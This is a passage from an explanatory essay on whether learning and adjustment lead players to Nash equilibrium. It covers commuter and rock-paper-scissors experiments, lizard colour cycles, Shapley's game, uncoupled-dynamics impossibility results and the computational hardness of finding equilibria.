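The economist Jack Ochs reviewed these experiments in 1998 and concluded that the totals looked like an equilibrium but the players' individual choices did not form one. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, suspected that the experiments had been too short. They showed that under two standard models of learning, players must eventually sort themselves into some who always enter and others who always stay out. They then had groups of six play for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, $8.20 each to two and $6.20 each to three, so in a pure equilibrium two players enter every round and the other four never do.

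The information players received made a large difference. Groups whose members learned only their own payoff after each round had not fully sorted themselves by the end, and neither had groups whose members also learned how many had entered. When players could see what each of the others had chosen, one of the three groups stayed sorted from round 54 on, another was sorted for the last 15 rounds, and the third was sorted for seven rounds but did not stay that way. Neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices would help. It probably helps because people can recognise a player who always enters and give way to that player, much as traders give way to an owner. However, there were only three such groups, and the difference between $8.20 and $8 gave players little reason to sort themselves quickly.

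In some experiments with groups of six and an entry fee, even the total number of entrants showed no sign of settling at equilibrium.

### Eighteen commuters for 200 days

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran a longer test with roads. (This is the Reinhard Selten whose theory of equilibrium selection came up earlier.) In each of 12 sessions, 18 students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for each driver on it, and the side road took 12 minutes plus 3 for each driver. In each period, a player earned 40 minus the travel time, in an experimental currency called Taler. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, so both roads take 30 minutes and everybody earns 10. Any six of the 18 could be on the side road, so there are 18,564 such equilibria, all strict.

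In half the sessions, players learned only the travel time on the road they had taken. In the other half, they learned both times. The averages were remarkably close to the prediction:

| | Equilibrium | Own time only | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 6 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Players changing road each period | 0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

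The fluctuations continued to the end of every session, and knowing both travel times reduced them only slightly. In the game's mixed equilibrium, every player takes the main road with probability 0.68. This would also produce fluctuations, but an average of 7.8 players would change roads in each period, 72% more than actually did. An average of 5.7 drivers would take the side road, clearly fewer than observed. Selten and colleagues concluded that the traffic fluctuated around the pure equilibrium without reaching it.

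Individual behaviour was further from any equilibrium. Of the 216 players, only four never changed road. About 44% tended to leave a road after a bad day and stay after a good one. Another 14% did the reverse, presumably because they expected others to crowd onto a road that had just been fast. The remaining 42% showed neither pattern strongly. On average, players who changed road more often earned less. A simulation reproduced much of this with players who started out identical and repeated whatever had paid off, so the 14% who did the reverse may have learned their habit during the game.

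With these travel times, fluctuations in the number of players on the side road reduced the group's total payoff by five times the variance of that number. The standard deviation ranged from 1.53 to 1.94 across the 12 sessions, so the 18 players lost between 12 and 19 Taler per period. That is about 7% to 10% of the 180 Taler they would have earned by settling down, even though the average traffic was almost perfect.

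### When more traffic brings chaos

Eighteen people adjusting to one another produced moderate fluctuations. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, asked what happens as the number of drivers grows. They treat traffic as a continuous flow, and their drivers use a learning method that is common in machine learning, the multiplicative weights update. Each driver has a probability of taking each road. After every journey, the driver multiplies a road's probability by (1 − ε) once for every minute that road took, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The number ε is the learning rate. If a share *x* of the traffic takes the first road today, tomorrow's share is

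*x*′ = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))),

where *b* is the equilibrium share. The number *a* is proportional to the total traffic multiplied by ln(1/(1 − ε)), so more drivers and faster learning have the same effect.

The traffic settles at equilibrium only if *a* is at most 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is 8 for an even split. In the example of the two roads, *a* is 2*N* × ln(1/(1 − ε)) for *N* drivers. This gives the following results:

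| Drivers | Learning rate | Where the traffic ends up | Average journey | Journey at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | settles at 25 and 25 | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 100 | 2% | settles at 50 and 50 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 5% | swings between 13 and 87 | 87 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 10% | swings between about 1 and 99 | 109 minutes | 60 minutes |

Drivers with a learning rate of 5% settle into a stable pattern as long as there are no more than about 78 of them. With more drivers, a gap of only a few makes a difference of several minutes, and they all react at once and overshoot. This happens at any learning rate, however small, once there is enough traffic.

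If the equilibrium is an even split, the traffic only alternates between two states. If one road is better and the equilibrium is, say, 70 to 30, the pattern becomes more complicated as traffic grows. It repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Cycles of every length exist, and some pairs of starting points produce traffic patterns that repeatedly come very close together and then separate.

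In all these cases, the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share. The formula above can be rewritten as

ln(*x*′/(1 − *x*′)) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − *a*(*x* − *b*).

Each day the left-hand quantity changes by −*a* times the amount by which traffic exceeded its equilibrium share. Because the swings stay within fixed limits, this quantity does too, so the average daily excess goes to zero over time. Someone who looked only at yearly traffic counts would think the drivers were in equilibrium.

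The average cost does not average out. When a road's cost is proportional to its traffic, equilibrium gives the lowest possible total, and Chotibut and colleagues show that the long-run cost is that minimum multiplied by

1 + (variance of *x*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

With an even split, total travel time approaches twice the minimum as traffic grows, which is the worst possible result. If drivers gradually reduce their learning rate, they will eventually settle, but the chaotic period before that can be arbitrarily long, and slowly growing traffic can make it permanent.

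The drivers in Selten's experiment did much better than this. In every session, the standard deviation of the number on the side road was below two drivers, slightly less than if each had chosen at random. In the model, all drivers react the same way on the same day, but the students reacted in different ways, and some did the opposite of the rest. These differences probably dampen the swings but may not remove them. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) reviews work in which complex behaviour persists when drivers learn at different rates or adapt their rates over time. Drivers who gradually forget old experience can, under some conditions, avoid chaos.

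Metaxas and Sapsis also add a rare disaster on one road, such as a serious accident, and let drivers keep a running estimate of the risk. The average again converges to equilibrium. But a stable equilibrium can now coexist with cycles or chaos, so whether the traffic ever settles depends on where it starts.

How much the variation matters depends on what is being forecast. A city that charges a flat toll can forecast a year's revenue from the equilibrium, because revenue depends only on the total number of cars. If the swings are large, a forecast of driving time from the same equilibrium would be a bad underestimate, because crowded days add more delay than quiet days save. The equilibrium also would not help someone who has to catch a train on a particular morning, or the owner of a 60-person bar who needs to know whether to expect 40 or 80 people on a given Thursday.

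## Rock, paper, scissors among lizards and people

The simulated drivers in the previous section overshot their equilibrium because they all reacted at once. Even a population that adjusts gradually can circle its equilibrium if each choice beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors. Male side-blotched lizards, which live in western North America, play something like this game when they compete for mates.

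In the breeding season a male's throat turns orange, blue or yellow, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males fight for large territories and guard as many as six females, according to The New York Times (2026). Blue males guard one or two females on a small territory and help one another against orange males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that other males are guarding. Orange males regularly take females from blue ones. Yellow males do well against orange ones, who have too much ground to watch, and badly against blue ones, who stay close to their mates.

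In 1996 the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively published six years of observations of lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County, California. Hilbe's *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2025) reproduces their article as its opening example. Sinervo and Lively marked the lizards, mapped their home ranges, and counted the females each male had to himself, plus his share of the females he shared with other males. Blue males peaked in 1991, orange in 1992, and yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue males were back by 1995. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced a blue male's count by 0.11 females and raised a yellow male's by 0.77. In 1995, each yellow neighbour reduced an orange male's count by 0.55.

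Six years is barely one turn of the cycle, so the effects of neighbours are better evidence than the sequence of peaks. But the cycle continued. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used counts up to 2013 and found oscillations of four to five years. In 1999 the researchers had also stocked three other sites with laboratory-bred young, so that each colour started as common at one of them. Within ten generations the populations were cycling in step, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to climate. UC Santa Cruz reports that Sinervo also found a second lizard species with the same three strategies, in which white-bellied males take the place of the blue ones.

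### One equilibrium, three kinds of behaviour

Lizards do not work out best responses, but successful types leave more offspring. Biologists describe this with the replicator equation. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i. Then

change in xᵢ per unit of time = xᵢ × (payoff to type i − average payoff in the population).

A type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that strategies can also spread by learning or copying, so the equation could also describe how people adjust. Under this rule, a population at a Nash equilibrium stays there unless disturbed, but a small disturbance may be enough to drive it away, as with the coin-tossing drivers.

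Suppose a winner at rock, paper, scissors gets w, a loser loses l, and a tie is worth 0. If a share r of the population plays rock, p plays paper and s plays scissors, rock earns ws − lp on average, paper earns wr − ls and scissors earn wp − lr. Whatever the sizes of w and l, the only Nash equilibrium is one third of each, where all three earn (w − l)/3.

The table shows, for three versions of the game, how fast each share initially grows or shrinks when the population starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors.

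| Payoffs | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2, lose 1 | −6% | +44% | −31% | spirals in to one third each |
| Win 1, lose 1 | 0% | +25% | −25% | circles and returns to its starting point |
| Win 1, lose 2 | +6% | +31% | −44% | spirals outwards |

Paper does best in all three versions, so its share grows. Rock, which is already too common, shrinks if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, but keeps growing if a loss subtracts more than a win adds.

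The product r × p × s shows that this pattern holds from any starting point. It is largest, at 1/27, when the three shares are equal, and it falls to zero when any type disappears. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three types, which works out as

(w − l) × ½[(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²].

The sum of the squares is positive unless the shares are all equal, so the direction depends only on whether w is larger than l. Near the equilibrium, each lap cuts the population's distance from it by about 70% when w = 2 and l = 1, and more than triples it when w = 1 and l = 2. If the three wins and three losses differ in size, Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the population spirals in if the product of the wins is larger than the product of the losses.

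### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a stricter condition than Nash's. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a small group of invaders using any other strategy dies out. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to strategy a against strategy b. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t:

1. u(s, s) ≥ u(t, s), and
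2. if u(s, s) = u(t, s), then u(s, t) > u(t, t).

Condition 1 is the Nash condition. Condition 2 applies to invaders who do as well against residents as residents do against one another, and requires that these invaders do worse against one another than residents do against them. Strict equilibria automatically meet both conditions because no invader ties. In a mixed equilibrium some invaders always tie, so its stability depends on condition 2.

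This test separates two mixtures from the first section that both satisfy the Nash definition. The drivers' coin-tossing equilibrium fails because a driver who tosses a coin averages −4.5 against an invader who always keeps left, while two such invaders get 1 each. The traders' even split between bold and cautious passes. A trader who is bold half the time averages 0.5 against a bold invader, while two bold invaders get 0 each. Against a cautious invader, the same trader averages 2.5, while two cautious invaders get 2 each.

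In rock, paper, scissors, where a win adds w and a loss subtracts l, a player who mixes the three equally averages (w − l)/3 against any opponent. Two rock-playing invaders get 0 from each other, so the equal mixture is evolutionarily stable if and only if w is greater than l. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with all the types present converges to an evolutionarily stable mixture that includes every type. Some games also have mixtures that are stable under this equation but not evolutionarily stable.

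Maynard Smith thought that game theory put too much emphasis on equilibrium, since evolution is "a process of continuous, or at least periodic, change". In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), he named two situations in which biologists have to study the change itself. If a game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, the population may cycle indefinitely, and if it has several, the outcome depends on where the population started, as it does with driving on the left or right.

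### Which game are the lizards playing?

Friedman and colleagues estimated the payoffs from the yearly counts. As expected, yellow did best against orange, blue against yellow and orange against blue. Each colour also did worst in a population made up of its own kind. That makes the equilibrium evolutionarily stable, so an undisturbed population should spiral in to it and stay there. Something must keep disturbing the real population. The likely causes, all included in the model, are chance in small populations and the effects of crowding and hot summers on each colour's success.

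All this work assumed the lizards inherit the three colours through three variants of one gene. Corl, Guzman and colleagues found only two variants in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (2026). Every orange male they tested had two copies of one variant, and nearly all blue males had at least one copy of the other. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and most were genetically like blue males. Corl and colleagues think a male with the blue variant turns yellow if he fails to get a territory. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes vacant.

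The replicator equation with three types that breed true is therefore the wrong model for these lizards, and the estimated payoffs may have to change. One version of the new model fits the timing better. It cycles every six generations, close to the five years seen in nature, while the old model took 44 generations. But in other versions the population settles down without cycling. Also, in 14 years of field data, the shares of blue and yellow males rose and fell together while orange moved the opposite way, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rotation in which blue replaces yellow.

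### Students who go round in circles

Experimenters can set the payoffs, so they can test the three versions of the game directly. In a 2012 study by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy, groups of eight played 100 rounds in which players lost 1 for each defeat and gained 3, 1 or 0.1 for each win. On average, players chose each move about a third of the time in all three versions. Groups strayed further from the equilibrium when a win was worth 0.1, as the theory predicts, but the researchers reported no cycles.

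In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) looked for cycles in longer games. They put 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, group members played in random pairs and then saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The equilibrium is stable only when a win pays more than 2.

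On average, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium. But the groups also tended to move from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. These cycles appeared at all five payoffs. The average lap took between 32 and 56 rounds, but the differences in speed between payoffs were not significant. The cycles were slightly faster in the second half of the game, so they were not dying out. If players had chosen independently at random in each round, as the mixed equilibrium requires, the groups would have had no preferred direction.

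Wang and colleagues traced the cycles to how players reacted to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their choice. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent, so someone who lost with rock to paper would tend to switch to scissors. A model using only the measured frequencies of these reactions gave nearly the right cycling speed at each payoff. This shows that these habits are enough to produce the cycles, though it is not an independent prediction because the frequencies came from the same rounds. Players with these habits still make each choice a third of the time over the long run, so average choices alone cannot distinguish them from players who randomise.

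Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let players continuously adjust their mixture of rock, paper and scissors. In each of 11 sessions, eight people played three-minute periods against the average choice of the whole group. A coloured triangle on the screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture. In one condition, a player's mixture changed as soon as they clicked. In another, it moved gradually, taking ten seconds to go from one pure choice to another.

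In the stable game, a win was worth 30 or 60 points more than a tie and a loss was worth 6 or 12 less. In the unstable game, these amounts were reversed. Both games have the same single Nash equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors.

In the unstable game, a population that always moves towards its current best response approaches a triangular loop and follows it forever. If the payoffs treated the three choices alike, the average over this loop would be one third each, the same as the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues chose an uneven equilibrium so that the two predictions would differ.

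| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average over the predicted loop, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Stable game, gradual changes | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Unstable game, gradual changes | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant changes | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |

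When changes were gradual, groups typically circled the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes. In a third game, with the order of the choices reversed, they circled in the opposite direction, as predicted. Cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one, where they shrank but did not die out. Cason and colleagues show that cycles can persist in a stable game if people adjust in large enough steps. Large steps also caused the problem on the two roads.

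The Nash equilibrium predicted average play fairly well everywhere, missing by at most about nine percentage points. In the unstable game, however, the average over the loop was closer, and players earned more than they would have in equilibrium. An earlier experiment by the same economists also supports the average over the loop, whose technical name is the "time average of the Shapley polygon", or TASP. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) added a fourth choice called Dumb and compared two versions of the game with the same equilibrium. Players who kept cycling were predicted to use Dumb much less in the unstable version, and when the stakes were high, they did.

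Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when players had to choose simultaneously every nine seconds. A later comment on their paper reported two mathematical mistakes in their counting and found significant cycles in those conditions too, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results.

### Does the equilibrium describe the average?

One defence of the Nash equilibrium is that it was only ever meant to describe average behaviour. Under the replicator equation it does describe the average, for much the same reason as it did for the simulated drivers, provided that no type ever comes close to dying out. Each type's growth rate then averages zero over a long period, so all types earn the same on average. Payoffs in this game are weighted sums of the shares, so the average shares must be those at which all payoffs are equal, which is the equilibrium. A population circling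 forever with payoffs of 1 and 1 therefore averages exactly one third of each type.

The argument fails if a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds. If a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, the population spirals outwards until nearly everyone plays rock, then nearly everyone plays paper, then scissors. Each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before. At the end of each phase, the latest favourite has accounted for about 57% of all the time so far, the previous one for 29% and the one before that for 14%. The next phase changes this ranking, so the running average never settles.

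Hofbauer et al., in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, explain this pattern by showing that the population at any moment is approximately a best response to its past average. The average therefore behaves like a population that moves towards best responses. For these payoffs, the strategies' shares at the corners of the triangular loop are 57%, 29% and 14%.

A real population would probably not last that long. Once paper has disappeared, rock drives out scissors and only rock remains. In Corl and colleagues' simulations of the old three-variant model, populations of 100 lizards lost at least one variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. In a model with two variants, where 40% of the males carrying the blue variant turned yellow, this happened in 3% of runs. Side-blotched lizards have kept their variety of colours for millions of years, but populations have lost it eight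 times.

Even where the equilibrium correctly predicts average play, Nash's reason for expecting it does not apply at any particular moment, because some players could do better by switching. When half the population plays rock, for example, anyone playing scissors would do better with paper.

The average is also meaningful only while the list of strategies stays the same. Common wall lizards, too, have several colour types that coexisted for millions of years. According to *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026), a new type has since spread through the species and is eliminating the older ones.

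## Shapley's game and the proofs that adjustment can miss equilibrium

In some versions of rock, paper, scissors, players' choices cycle around the equilibrium but match it on average. In 1964 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a game in which a natural way of learning fails to reach the equilibrium even on average. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou's *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), people had until then widely believed that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium play.

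Two players, Row and Column, each choose A, B or C. Row scores 1 by choosing the same letter as Column. Column scores 1 by choosing the letter after Row's, with A following C. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time. Three of the nine cells give both players zero, so each player averages 1/3 a round and they average 2/3 between them.

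Shapley's players learn by fictitious play, a method that dates from around 1950. In every round, each player assumes that the other picks letters at random in the proportions seen so far, and chooses the best response to those proportions. Suppose that both start with A and that a player who finds two letters equally good repeats the last choice. The game then goes like this:

| Rounds | Row | Column | Who scores |
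|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Row |
| 2–3 | A | B | Column |
| 4–7 | B | B | Row |
| 8–14 | B | C | Column |
| 15–26 | C | C | Row |
| 27–45 | C | A | Column |
| 46–74 | A | A | Row |
| 75–118 | A | B | Column |

After round 1, Column has seen Row play only A, so Column moves to B. Row switches to B once Column has played B more often than A. Column stays at B until Row has also played B more often than A, then moves to C. After six steps they are back where they started, and the cycle never ends. Each step eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because a longer history takes more new rounds to outweigh. The overall proportions therefore never settle. After 45 rounds, C makes up 69% of Row's choices, and after 118 rounds A makes up 64%.

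The players do better by failing to learn the equilibrium. They never land on a cell where both get zero, so their combined payoff is 1 in every round, 50% more than they would get on average in equilibrium.

Most people would probably react sooner than Row, who chooses C nineteen times in a row, from round 27 to round 45, and scores nothing. But giving more weight to recent rounds does not remove the cycle. If each observation lost 5% of its weight every round, the steps would stop growing and last eight rounds each. Biggar and Papadimitriou also note that many other learning rules, including the replicator equation, end up in the same cycle.

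### Players who ignore each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), traced the problem to what players know. They call an adjustment rule uncoupled if each player's next move can depend on what everyone is doing and on that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's. Best responses, fictitious play and the replicator equation are all uncoupled. The restriction is natural because it is much easier to see what other people do than why they do it. Without it, convergence can be trivial, since in a game with one equilibrium a rule could work out that equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and move each player straight towards it.

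Hart and Mas-Colell considered smooth rules without randomness, in which the next move depends only on the current state. They proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind reliably reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They did not assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs, so a cleverer rule of the same kind would fail too.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds gets a payoff of 1. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins.

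If player 3's prize for succeeding with heads rises from 1 to 1.083, player 3 is indifferent between heads and tails only when player 1 chooses heads 52% of the time. So the new equilibrium has player 1 at 52% and the others at 50%. An adjustment rule that converges to equilibrium must leave player 1's probability unchanged there. Because player 1 cannot see player 3's prize, the rule must also leave player 1 at 52% in the original game when the others are at 50%.

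The argument works for any percentage close to 50 and for any of the three players, so in the original game a player who strays from 50% while the others stay there does not move back. Hart and Mas-Colell wrote the players' movements near the equilibrium as a three-by-three table of numbers. The diagonal entries, which show how each player's own deviation affects that player's movement, are all zero. Every small disturbance can die out only if the diagonal entries add up to a negative number, so some disturbance does not die out, and the players do not reliably return to equilibrium. The proof needs only games whose payoffs are very close to Jordan's.

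This result contrasts with Brandenburger and Aumann's observation that rational players who know one another's choices are in equilibrium. Players following an uncoupled rule can use the same information and still may never reach the equilibrium.

### What luck, memory and Bayesian reasoning recover

Rules that include randomness can avoid the theorem's conclusion. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell studied players who remember the last two rounds. A player whose last choice was a best response repeats it if everyone made the same choices in both rounds, and otherwise picks at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the players eventually reach it by chance and stay there. Two drivers choosing a side of the road would usually settle within a few rounds, but twenty people with two options each have more than a million possible combinations, so their search could take far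 longer.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young designed an uncoupled rule in which each player acts on a hypothesis about how the others behave, tests it against what they do, and replaces it with a random one if it fails. Under this rule, play is close to equilibrium most of the time. But even a correct hypothesis occasionally fails by chance, so the players keep leaving the equilibrium.

Bayesian learners start with beliefs about the strategies the others might be using and update those beliefs as they play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually come close to playing an equilibrium if their initial beliefs rule out nothing that can happen, which is a demanding condition. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use. Each player acts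 on a prediction, but the other sees the action and changes strategy, so the prediction fails.

Kalai and Lehrer's result also concerns equilibria of the whole repeated game, which has many more equilibria than a single round. Two patient players could rotate through the six cells of Shapley's cycle, earning an average of 1/2 each per round. Either could deter the other from breaking the rotation by threatening to choose at random from then on, which would reduce both averages to 1/3. So the cycle can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the players to choose each letter with probability one third in every round.

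### A ring of equilibria

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether players who know everyone's payoffs can always find a rule that works. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) that they cannot, if convergence means something fairly strict. Their example is an older game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
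|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top and Left is an equilibrium. Column can switch to Right without gaining or losing, and Top and Right is an equilibrium too. In the same way, Row can then switch to Middle, Column to Centre, Row to Bottom, Column to Left, and Row back to Top. Every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a six-sided ring.

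Milionis and colleagues require that a rule leave players at rest at every equilibrium. They also require a score that falls whenever the players are out of equilibrium and is constant along the ring. A rule that met both conditions would draw all mixtures into a thin band around the ring while keeping the ring fixed. The space of mixtures has no hole and the band has one, so this is impossible without a tear, just as a drumskin cannot be pressed flat against its rim while it is attached all the way round.

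Whether adjustment converges can depend on the definition of convergence. Imagine a disc whose rim consists of equilibria, where every point inside moves straight up and slows to a stop as it nears the rim. Every path ends at an equilibrium. But if players at the bottom of the rim slip slightly inwards, they will travel all the way to the top. Small slips along the rim can then take them back to the bottom, because every point on it is at rest. However small the errors, the players can go round forever. Milionis and colleagues do not count this as convergence, although a reader who requires only that each path end at an equilibrium might.

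The example is also degenerate, because the ring depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games lack such ties, and changing the payoffs slightly at random would leave a finite, odd number of separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that in such a game it always works to choose one equilibrium and have everybody move straight toward it.

They have a partial answer to the objection about ties. If the target includes approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching, the ring becomes a thick band that survives small changes in the payoffs. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), puts that amount at up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. But the theorem for approximate equilibria assumes that players stop moving as soon as they are approximately in equilibrium, so it doesn't cover people who keep making small improvements.

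### Converging rules that nobody can follow

Heading straight for an equilibrium is an odd model of learning, since the players have to know where it is before they start, and that is hard to work out in large games. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but computer scientists have proved that finding one, even with two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. A typical problem in the class describes an enormous set of one-way paths and gives the start of one of them. That path must have an end, and the task is to find an end of some path. Following the path step by step may take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a short cut that always works. Such a short cut would mean that PPAD equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The computer scientist Kamal Jain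 has said that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras ask whether players could compute each step of a converging learning rule in a reasonable time, however many steps it takes to converge. They show that players can't do this for a rule that moves them straight towards a chosen equilibrium, unless P equals PPAD. Each step of such a rule gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues found an efficient way to locate an equilibrium on a known line. Anyone who could compute a single step efficiently could therefore compute an equilibrium efficiently.

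They also built a more elaborate rule, which cuts the space of mixtures into slabs and guides the players to a different equilibrium in each slab and on each boundary between slabs. An efficient version could be used to determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium, another problem computer scientists believe is intractable. More generally, they considered rules with a score that falls as the players approach equilibrium. If both the rule and the score were easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which would be almost as surprising.

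From these results they conjectured that if some rule converges to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then P = PPAD. This Impossibility Conjecture is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps could still take a billion years to converge, which would not contradict anything known about the difficulty of finding equilibria.

Biggar and colleagues also proved that a common style of proof will probably not work. In this style, a prover asks what the supposed converging rule does at certain points and uses the answers to find an equilibrium. But an opponent can answer every question with the steps of a familiar rule that doesn't always converge. The prover could have computed those steps alone, so the answers don't help, and the opponent can still construct a converging rule that matches them.

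The conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026. The closest later result, *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, November 2026), concerns local equilibria, where the payoff formula gives no player a reason to make a small change. In its example, two players with directly opposed interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1. The local equilibria form a six-sided loop and one separate point, and the drumskin argument applies again. As with Kohlberg and Mertens's ring, the obstacle survives small changes in the payoffs if the target includes approximate equilibria. But the result does not address how hard the steps are to compute, and it still does not exclude a rule that goes to one chosen equilibrium.

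### Where learning does arrive

Learning does succeed in some important families of games that Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover. In games with a potential function, such as the choice between two roads, players who adjust one at a time eventually settle. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, fictitious play leads the average choices to an equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951. Hart and Mas-Colell explain why these families are easier. In a zero-sum game, for example, players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's, so they lose no information by using an uncoupled rule.

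Strict equilibria are also easy to learn for players who start close to one. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (2020), Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues studied a large family of rules in which each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned and favours the options with the highest totals. The simulated drivers on two roads follow a rule of this kind when their steps are small. Under all these rules, in almost every game, players who start near an equilibrium move to it and stay there if and only if it is strict. This supports using Nash equilibrium to study conventions such as keeping left, which is a strict equilibrium.

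Mixed equilibria can sometimes hold players nearby in a weaker sense. So and Ma showed in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) that if a mixed equilibrium is stable under a broad range of adjustment rules, no nearby combination of strategies can be better for everybody, after setting aside any part of a player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Shapley's equilibrium fails this condition. If Column always chose B and Row tossed a coin between A and B, each would average 1/2 instead of 1/3, and even a small move by both in that direction helps both.

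### Learning from regret

Another kind of learning works in every game but leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. If Row has often chosen A, Row can calculate how much more B would have earned in those rounds. This difference is Row's regret. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell proposed that players switch from their current choice to another with a probability proportional to the regret. If everyone does so, the frequencies of the combinations of choices approach the set of correlated equilibria, the patterns that a shared signal such as a traffic light can support. The players need no actual signal, because the history of play that they all see takes its place.

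Shapley's game has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players a higher average payoff than its Nash equilibrium. A referee picks one of the six cells of the cycle at random and tells each player only their own letter. If Row hears A, Column is equally likely to have A or B. A and B would each win half the time and C would never win, so Row has no reason to disobey. The same reasoning applies to Column, and each player's average payoff is 1/2. Regret-based learning can end at this equilibrium, but it doesn't have to.

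Most research on learning uses a cruder measure, the difference between a player's total earnings and what the best single option would have earned if played in every round. Under a no-regret rule, the average difference per round shrinks to zero. The frequencies of play then approach a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would gain by ignoring the signal and committing in advance to one choice.

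In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues showed how little this guarantees. They constructed no-regret rules under which players end up using only options that are worse than some alternative no matter what the others do. They also showed that the finer measure of regret can fall as fast as theory allows while day-to-day play remains chaotic.

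### How common is failure?

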